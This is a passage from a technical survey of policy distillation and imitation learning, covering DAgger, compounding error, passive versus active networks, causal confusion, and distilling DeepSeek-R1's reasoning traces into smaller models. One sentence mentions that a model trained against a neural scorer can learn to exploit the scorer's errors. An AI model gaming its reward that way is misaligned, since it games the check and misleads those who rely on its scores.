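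A student with a specialist teacher for each task reached a score of 73.8. The network without a teacher needed 9.58 times as many frames as this student to reach 50, not counting the frames used to train the teachers.

One task was a game of laser tag against a single opponent. The players met so rarely that neither the network trained without a teacher nor the specialist for that task learned to play. The student did learn, because another of its teachers had learned laser tag against three opponents, where rewards came more often. The student still had to act in training, but its teachers had done the hardest part of the exploration.

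In Spigler's method, the student copies the teacher and also learns from rewards through PPO, which gives it a further advantage over pure copying. On four games with levels that the networks had not seen in training, small students trained this way reached 93% of the teacher's score, compared with 78% for students that played but learned only from the teacher. Spigler also damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their weights. On four Atari games, the damaged teachers kept 34% of their original score, and large students that only copied them reached 40% or 46%, depending on whether the teacher or the student played. Students that also learned from rewards reached 64%, though the margins of error were wide.

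### Uses in robotics

Spigler observes that compression, the original purpose of distillation, is uncommon in deep reinforcement learning because researchers already keep the networks small to shorten training. They more often use policy distillation to merge skills or to change what a policy takes as input. In a 2023 project Spigler describes, researchers merged five teachers, for climbing, leaping, crawling, tilting and running, into one policy for a four-legged robot. They used DAgger, a method in which the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student reaches.

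In other projects, the teacher learns from exact measurements of its surroundings, and the student learns to produce the same actions from camera images. The student can then work where those measurements aren't available, but it may lack information that the teacher's choices depend on. Suppose a teacher knows which of two closed boxes contains a tool and always opens the right one. A student that sees only two closed boxes learns to open either with equal probability. It doesn't learn to look for clues first, because the teacher never needed to.

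## Why learning from another agent's record can fail

Each action a student takes affects what it sees next. If it steers slightly too far left, it ends up closer to the edge of the road than its teacher ever was. Its training data offer little guidance there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. A classifier that reads handwritten digits doesn't have this problem, because misreading one digit doesn't affect the next one it sees.

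### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step costs at most 1, and the student disagrees with its teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the teacher reaches. The student's total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most

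$$T^2\varepsilon$$

on average. $T$ appears twice because a longer task gives the student more chances to make a first mistake and more time to suffer from it. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10%, and a mistake can cost up to 100, which gives an extra cost of up to 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figure would be 0.1.

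The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as its input. It makes one mistake in a thousand predictions as long as that input is correct. When it has to use its own predictions as input, it can average 4.7 mistakes in 100 items.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works as follows:

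1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student trains on the records.
2. The student performs the task, and its mistakes take it into situations that the teacher would have avoided.
3. The teacher labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. The researchers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new student on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

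After the last round, the researchers keep the best-performing student. The teacher can make some of the moves in the early rounds, since a poor student may waste time in situations a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost approaches

$$uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the students reach, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If a wrong action can ruin the whole attempt, such as by driving off a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

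Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls. Students trained only on laps driven by a person kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because the laps were all very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. A student trained with DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after fifteen.

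In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped from some distance, so the records didn't show what to do when Mario was already touching an obstacle. Students trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the teacher then labelled those situations with the right action.

DAgger requires the student to act during training and the teacher to be available to label what happens, so an archive of old games is not enough.

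### When cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can handle long tasks better than the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound suggests. The paper analyses students trained on the log loss, $-\log P_S(a)$, where $a$ is the teacher's action. Rusu and colleagues used this loss when they kept only the teacher's best action, and it is also standard in supervised fine-tuning.

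In the older bound, doubling the length of a task doubles both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake can do. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of a mistake need not grow. They use the probability that the student departs from the teacher at any point in the whole attempt. The two take the same actions until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. It can therefore be estimated from the teacher's records, even though the student will do the acting later.

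After $n$ recorded attempts, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student can represent, and $\delta$ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the only reward is 1 for winning at the end, $R$ is 1 for short and long games alike. If every step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

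The result requires that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. If the parameters differ between steps, $|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task. The teacher must also always choose the same action in the same situation. If it chooses partly at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens, the shortfall may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it would take four times as many records.

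Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, no method that lets the student act and consult the teacher can improve on cloning for every set of policies, even when the teacher can easily recover from mistakes.

Another test of the theory used students with the same network design as their teachers but new random weights. Longer episodes didn't increase the students' shortfall on a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beam Rider, but they did on a task that involved closing open brackets in the right order. This is probably because longer bracket sequences required a more complex policy, which is harder to learn.

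These results don't contradict the racing experiment. The student there was a linear controller that took a 25-by-19-pixel image as input, and such a simple controller probably couldn't reproduce a human driver's steering exactly. When the student can't represent the teacher's policy, task length can matter again.

Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task in which acting helps a great deal. The teacher's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second can correct any mistake in the first. A student that learns from records has to copy the complicated rule, while one that acts can get the first step wrong, ask the teacher what to do next, and learn the much simpler correction. The researchers admit the example is somewhat contrived.

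### Two networks that learn from the same games

Students can fail for a different reason when they learn from the rewards in another agent's records instead of copying its actions. Ostrovski and colleagues studied this failure with the pairs of active and passive Atari networks described earlier, which they call tandems.

The idea came from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled what they saw by moving. According to Ostrovski and colleagues, only the kitten that moved for itself developed adequate vision.

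In the Atari version, both networks were DQNs that started from different random weights. The active network played for 200 million steps, and both networks trained on a memory of its most recent million moves.

The passive network generally performed worse than the active one across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for actions the active network usually took, but less so for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

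Suppose that in some Breakout position the active network nearly always moves left, which is worth 2.0. The records then contain hardly any moves to the right, so both networks have little data for estimating the value of moving right. If the active network estimates it at 2.3, it moves right, misses the ball and lowers its estimate. If the passive network makes the same estimate, it can't correct it by trying the move, because it isn't playing, so it moves right when the researchers test it.

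The passive network in this experiment had to learn the game from scratch. In a second version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then copied it. They froze the original, which kept playing to generate new data, and continued training only the copy. The copy started with all the original's skill and trained on data from its own initial policy, but it quickly lost that skill in all but the easiest games.

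### Why the passive network fails

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes, mostly on four games: Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

One was bootstrapping. A DQN doesn't wait until the end of a game to learn what an action was worth. It adds the immediate reward to its own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is a possible action there, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. (The networks in the experiment used a slightly modified version.) If the network overestimates the value of one situation, the error can spread to the situations that lead to it. To test this, the researchers gave the passive network targets calculated from the active network's estimates, so that both networks trained on identical targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive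 network still failed in all but the easiest games.

Another experiment removed bootstrapping altogether by training a copy of a skilled network to predict the total reward that actually followed each recorded move. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed. Bootstrapping therefore isn't the main cause of the errors, although it makes them larger.

The range of actions in the data mattered more. When the active network made more random moves, the passive network came closer to matching it, presumably because the records showed the results of more of the actions the passive network might take. A larger memory also helped, but mostly by delaying the decline. Ostrovski and colleagues think this is why passive training worked much better in an earlier study by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, whose dataset contained all 200 million steps of a training run,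 not just the latest million.

The remaining possible cause was the neural network itself. The same weights in a network help determine many values, so training on common actions can also change the estimates for rare ones. This wouldn't happen in a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. When the passive network shared the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last, it played about as well as the active one. Training the passive network more on the same data made it worse, so the problem wasn't simply too little training. The effect of the network's size is unclear, because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite accounts of the effects of width and depth.

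The gap between the passive and active networks narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from games it had played itself. The gap disappeared when the training data was an equal mix of its own and the active network's.

### Copying the values instead of learning them

Ostrovski and colleagues briefly report a test that matters more for distillation than any of these. They trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's values for every action, instead of training it on rewards. The passive network still chose no moves during training. The gap between the two networks became much smaller, and in some games it closed completely.

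This suggests that most of the original failure came from what the passive network had to learn, not from its inability to act. To learn from rewards, it has to work out the value of actions that hardly appear in the data. The active network's outputs include an estimate for every action, even those it never takes, so a student trained on them in the Breakout example learns directly that moving right is a bad idea. A student that receives only moves and scores, as it might from an archive of old games, doesn't get these estimates.

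The remaining gap may come from compounding error, since the student still has to act on its own in the test. The loss function may also contribute, because the passive network was matching raw values, which worked badly for Rusu and colleagues in Breakout. Another possible explanation is that the active network's values kept changing throughout the experiment, whereas Rusu and colleagues' teachers had finished learning.

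### Learning the wrong cue

A student can predict its teacher's actions almost perfectly without learning what causes them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a student that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the student may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. When the student drives, the light stays off until the student brakes, so a student that relies only on the light never starts braking.

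To test for this kind of mistake, de Haan and colleagues trained students to play Pong from an expert's games. In one version, they added a number to the screen that showed the player's previous action. Because players often repeat an action, the number helps predict the next one. Students that could see it predicted the expert's moves better in games they hadn't trained on, but earned less reward when they played. In their own games, the number showed their own previous action instead of an expert's.

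The added number is artificial, but de Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from other researchers, who trained students to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Students that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than students without it. When they drove the car themselves, they went only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which a student that can see the past learns to repeat the previous action.

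More records of the same kind may not reveal the error, because the misleading cue predicts the agent's actions in all of them. De Haan and colleagues solved this by letting the student act. They trained one network that could ignore any combination of its inputs, tried different combinations in the game, and favoured those that earned more reward. On two simple control tasks, this search took only tens of episodes. In Pong, the method removed the disadvantage caused by the number.

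Other solutions require less interaction or none. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* never lets the student act during training, but the researchers must know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs the student should ignore. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and addresses it with recordings of where people look. Each method adds information that the original records of situations and actions don't contain.

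### When the teacher knows too much

Sometimes the student can't see the real reason for the teacher's action, as with the robot and the two closed boxes. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

They prove that a student that copies such a teacher as closely as possible learns an average of the teacher's actions:

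$$\pi_S(o) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_T(s) \mid o]$$

where $o$ is what the student sees and $s$ is the full situation, which the teacher may know. The robot's teacher opened each box half the time, so the average is an even chance of opening either.

Averaging can lead to a much worse policy than the best one available to the student. Weihs and colleagues show this with a game in which the player chooses a door. The first door has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The others are unlocked, but only one hides a reward of 2, and the rest carry a penalty of 2. The door with the reward of 2 changes every game.

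The teacher knows where the good door is and always opens it. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and scores an average of −0.67. The student would do better to learn the code, which stays the same in every game and guarantees a reward of 1. But the teacher never enters the code in its games because it doesn't need to.

In their experiment with this game, students that only imitated scored −0.59, and agents that learned only from rewards scored 0. Combining imitation with rewards in the usual ways gave −0.17. A student that starts by imitating has to unlearn its preference for the unlocked doors and then find the code by chance. Weihs and colleagues' method, which scored 1, trains a second policy purely by imitation to find out where the student can reproduce the teacher's choices. The student mainly copies the teacher in those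 situations and mainly learns from rewards in the others.

The problem also appears when the teacher sees only slightly more than the students. In another experiment, students had to find a goal in a grid but could see only a few squares around them. Cloning worked almost perfectly when the teacher could see as far as the students, but they did much worse when it could see even slightly farther.

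A teacher that has to find things out for itself is more useful to a student that will face the same uncertainty than one that already knows the answers. Lampinen and colleagues' student learned to experiment because its teacher didn't know the causal links either, so the teacher's records showed how to discover them.

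## Training students on the written solutions of reasoning models

A reasoning model starts each problem without knowing the answer, so its trace records a search. Training a student on these traces gives it examples of how to search as well as the answers, whereas a teacher that always knew the answer would not provide examples of searching. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models trained on reasoning traces.

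### How DeepSeek-AI made the examples

DeepSeek-AI began with exploration, using reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base into R1-Zero. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers, code that passed a set of tests, and solutions that marked off the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. As R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its traces.

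R1-Zero may not have discovered all of this by itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the web pages used to train R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may already have learned indirectly from other systems.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI therefore went through several more stages:

1. It collected a few thousand examples, based on R1-Zero's correct solutions and rewritten to be readable, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
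2. It trained the resulting model by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. This intermediate model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems. DeepSeek-AI kept the correct ones and removed those that were hard to read, which left about 600,000.
4. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
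5. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection, then used reinforcement learning again to produce R1.

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the six students, four Qwen models and two Llama models, on the collection from step 4. Training took two or three passes through the data and used no reinforcement learning. The 804,745 samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Nearly half the samples are mathematics and about a quarter are code, while only about 10,000 are science questions.

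Keeping only correct solutions changes what the student copies. If the teacher writes solution $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_T(y\mid x)$, the solutions that remain follow the distribution

$$\tilde{\pi}_T(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{P_T(\text{correct}\mid x)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher solves a question once in five attempts. The filter removes the four failures, so a student that copied the remaining distribution perfectly would solve the question every time. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without exploring, though it gets no examples for questions that the teacher never solves.

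### What the student learns to predict

The students trained by supervised fine-tuning, whose usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's solution, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the solution before that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution. A token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.1.

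This looks like the loss that worked poorly in Breakout, which kept only the teacher's best action. But a language model's tokens are samples from its distribution, so they are not always its favourites. Suppose that at some point the teacher continues with "so" 60% of the time and with "wait" 40% of the time. Over many traces, the student sees both in roughly those proportions, and its loss is lowest when its own probabilities match them. On average,

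$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde{\pi}_T}\left[-\log P_S(y\mid x)\right] = H(\tilde{\pi}_T) + D_{KL}(\tilde{\pi}_T\,\|\,P_S)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the filtered solutions, which the student can't change. Training therefore reduces the KL divergence, as it does with Hinton and colleagues' soft targets, but it takes more examples because each position shows only one sampled token. In return, the student needs only the teacher's text. This makes it easy to train Qwen and Llama models on the output of a DeepSeek model, even though they divide text into tokens differently.

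During training, the student only predicts the next token of the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue from its own mistakes, so errors could compound over thousands of tokens. Reasoning traces probably reduce this danger, because the teacher often makes a mistake and then corrects it within the same trace. The recorded laps in the kart-racing experiment rarely contained such recoveries.

### How much of the teacher's skill the students acquired

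The intermediate model wrote the reasoning samples, so it is a more suitable comparison for the students than the finished R1. It scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, while the finished R1 scored 79.8%. The table uses figures from *DeepSeek-R1* for the intermediate model and for several models that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming-contest problems.

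| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate model (wrote the reasoning samples) | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| V3-Base after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

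The second row comes from step 5, before the final reinforcement learning. It is in effect a distillation experiment with a teacher and student of the same size, though DeepSeek-AI does not present it as one. V3-Base learned from another model's solutions and did at least as well as that model on all three tests. The filter may explain its higher AIME score, although the difference is only about one problem in 30.

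The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student was almost as good as the intermediate model at mathematics, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was nearly the same (1691 against 1687). But it scored nearly nine points lower on GPQA Diamond, whose questions probably depend more on knowledge that 10,000 science samples can't supply. Consistent with this, the largest student, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had the best GPQA score of the six (65.2%) but did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter student.

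The smaller students' lower scores seem to reflect inconsistency as much as a lack of ability. When DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, the same score the 32-billion-parameter student reached with this method. The students also differed in more than size, because the 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter ones started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

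### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-AI also tested whether a smaller model could learn as much from its own attempts as from a larger model's solutions. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 solutions per step, the model made over five million attempts at problems in mathematics, code and science. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on the larger model's solutions. It also scored lower on every other test that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for both models. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its AIME score only to 60.0%, so inconsistency between attempts does not explain the whole gap.

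The two models had the same starting point, but the student learned from solutions found by a model with 671 billion parameters, while the other model had to find every solution itself. The experiment therefore compares learning from a much stronger model's exploration with exploring as a weaker model.

The result also depends on how the reinforcement learning is done. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model. Their first attempt, with the same basic algorithm as DeepSeek-AI's, reached 30% on AIME 2024. After several changes they reached 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek-AI had used. One change was to leave out questions where the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed, since the model learns nothing from them.

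A better recipe added 20 points, but the score was still more than 20 points below DeepSeek-AI's student. Training on a teacher's traces did not guarantee a higher score either. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 model, which had the same number of parameters and learned from 1,000 Gemini traces, also scored 50% in its basic form. DeepSeek-AI's student had a stronger teacher than s1 and hundreds of times as many examples.

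The starting model matters too. DeepSeek-AI's early attempts to apply reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model. The 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a newer base model, reached 55.5%.

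These scores date from early 2025, and students improved quickly once they had better teachers and base models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a later version of R1 as the teacher. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored about 87% on AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning, compared with 69.7% for DeepSeek-AI's student of the same size. Part of the difference may be because Wang and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, about twice DeepSeek-AI's limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* warns that open reasoning models often differ in training data, reasoning style, computing budget and method of choosing an answer all at once, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much any one of these matters.

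DeepSeek-AI's comparison is therefore best read as showing only that, for a mid-sized model with a far stronger teacher available, training on the teacher's solutions worked better than just over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning from scratch. A longer reinforcement learning run might have closed the gap.

### Better odds or new solutions

One explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to produce more often the solutions it could already produce occasionally, whereas distillation gives it new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

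$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the original model has a 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model will never solve the second.

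Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. A model trained with DAPO started well ahead of its base model but was also overtaken.

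A base model might guess the right number after enough attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution must pass every test. They also report that base models give high probabilities to the solutions that trained models write, but this analysis covered only two AIME problems.

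By contrast, DeepSeek-AI's distilled 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that it learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. They tested only one distilled student, so the finding about distillation has much less support than the one about reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear where the new solutions came from, because R1 also got its skill from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, then V3-Base could already produce R1's solutions occasionally, and the student benefited from the size and pretraining of a model almost a hundred times larger. Yue and colleagues' main experiments went up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish whether this is true of a model as large as V3-Base.

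The exploration was useful even in that case. A solution that appears once in 250 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Reinforcement learning uses a checker to find such solutions during training and makes them common, so the model can write hundreds of thousands of good examples with a reasonable amount of compute. Whether this counts as discovery is partly a matter of degree, since even random tokens would produce a correct solution after enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as a realistic limit.

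Much more reinforcement learning might also change the result, a possibility Yue and colleagues leave open. When they let the model make 32 attempts at each training question instead of eight, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can move the trained model. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, training shrank the range of problems the model could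 solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. Both results can therefore be right, for different tasks and lengths of training. *ProRL* started from DeepSeek-AI's 1.5-billion-parameter student, so the new solutions came from exploration by a model that had first learned by copying.

### What in a trace teaches the student

s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples, nearly half of them marked wrong. This suggests that traces transfer more than answers, since a thousand answers would do little for problems the student had never seen. DeepSeek-AI found a similar effect on a much larger model, V3-Base. Fine-tuning on the few thousand examples from step 1 raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on the full 800,000 instead raised it to 78.1%. The two sets came from different versions of the teacher, so the comparison is rough, but the few thousand traces brought most of the gain. This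 fits Muennighoff and colleagues' suggestion that such training activates an existing ability.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the way an argument moved from step to step mattered more for their student model than whether each statement was true. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 traces and tested how damaging the traces affected its accuracy. Using traces with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2%. Shuffling or deleting steps, so that one no longer followed from another, lowered it far more.

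This may be why human-written solutions make poor examples. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that they often don't show the solver reflecting on a step or checking it. Cutting the dead ends from successful sessions, as Gwern expected developers to do, may also remove demonstrations of how to notice a dead end and leave it. However, neither Li and colleagues' experiment nor DeepSeek-AI's results isolate that effect, and some dead ends surely just waste tokens.

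A high-scoring model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that ran more than a thousand controlled experiments, compared sources of training data. Students learned more from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made by Alibaba, than from R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Removing solutions with wrong answers brought little benefit, but collecting several solutions to each question helped.

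Small students may have trouble learning from traces that suit larger ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to about three billion parameters often learned more from short solutions, or from a smaller teacher, than from a strong teacher's long traces. The paper calls this the learnability gap. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from large and small teachers, reduced the gap.

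The gap doesn't always stop a small student from learning from a strong teacher. DeepSeek-AI's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 samples, many of them long. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The student had far more examples than those in the learnability study, and it started from a model specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek-AI didn't compare R1 with a weaker teacher, so the result doesn't show that R1 was the best teacher for it.

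Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) review other research in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* and note that weaker students benefit from reasoning in coarser steps, while stronger students can use finer ones. Traces also work better when their individual steps look natural to the student. Zhu and colleagues' regression example illustrates the same point on a smaller scale.

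### Reinforcement learning after distillation

DeepSeek-AI expected its students to improve substantially with reinforcement learning, but left that to others. A student that undergoes reinforcement learning is no longer passively trained, since it learns from its own attempts. People can still use it as a model that only returns text.

Wang and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter student in stages. Reinforcement learning first improved the general quality of its answers, then its ability to follow instructions, and then its mathematics, programming and software repair. The table compares the student before and after all these stages with its teacher, a later version of R1 with 671 billion parameters.

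| Test | Student after copying | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.9% | 89.7% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.3% | 69.6% | 81.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 7.0% | 10.5% | 7.0% |

Training on the teacher's solutions had already brought the student close to its teacher in mathematics, and reinforcement learning added little there. It added much more in programming, enough for the student to overtake a teacher with almost fifty times as many parameters. The science score hardly changed, perhaps because practice with a checker improves how a model uses its knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge. R1's own final training stage had a somewhat similar result. Its score on AIME, a mathematics test, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while its programming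 rating on Codeforces rose from 1746 to 2029.

All these scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the student can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues tested this with DeepCoder-14B, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-AI's 14-billion-parameter student. On LiveCodeBench, DeepCoder followed the usual pattern: it did better than the original student when both had a few attempts, but solved a narrower range of problems when both had many. The improvement with few attempts matters more to someone who wants one good program, but the student that only copied may be more useful to someone who can run hundreds of candidates through a set of tests.

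Woodward and colleagues compared further practice with further copying, starting with DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter student. They used quantum field theory problems that required the model to write each result as a short Python function. A program ran the function on a few inputs and compared its outputs with those of a reference solution, so a wrong formula was very unlikely to pass.

The student had already learned to reason from R1's records. One copy then learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, while another learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, had written for the same problems. Both copies improved on every set of test problems, but the gains from supervised fine-tuning were mostly on artificial problems like those in the training set. The reinforcement learning copy was better able to apply its new training to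 unfamiliar problems, doing better on those adapted from textbooks and research papers and on a separate theoretical physics test. This is one small student in one field, and a different teacher might have produced more useful solutions.

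## Letting the student try and the teacher grade

In the quantum field theory experiment, one copy of the student practised on its own attempts and the other learned from text written by a larger model. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having a teacher grade every token of the student's own attempts. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained, as in DAgger. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is off-policy distillation.

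### How the teacher grades an attempt

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article that the AI company published in 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes several attempts at each question in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to every token, given the question and the student's text up to that point. The teacher writes nothing itself, so this takes one pass through the network.
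3. Each token gets a reward, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable. The updated student then writes the next batch.

If $x$ is the question and $y$ is an attempt of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_S}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

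where $P_S$ is the student's distribution and $P_T$ the teacher's. The student comes first in the formula, which makes this the reverse KL divergence. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces reduces the forward divergence, in which the teacher comes first.

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, "so" and "wait". The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The reverse divergence is

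$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.877 - 0.294 \approx 0.58$$

The forward divergence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx -0.251 + 0.785 \approx 0.53$$

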